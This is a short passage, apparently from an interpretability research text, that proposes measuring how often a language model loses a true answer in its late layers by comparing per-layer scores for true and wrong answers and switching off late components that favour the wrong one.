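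Net figures can hide many changes in both directions, and multiple-choice questions are an imperfect guide to open ones. To count directly how often a model loses the true answer late, researchers could take facts the model can complete in their original passages and select the questions about them that it answers wrongly. At each layer, they would compare the model's scores for the true answer and the wrong answer it gave, using pairs of similar length and wording. Where the true answer scored higher at an earlier layer, they would switch off the late components that favoured the wrong answer and check whether the model then answered correctly. Repeating the procedure on correctly answered questions would show how often those components are needed for correct answers.
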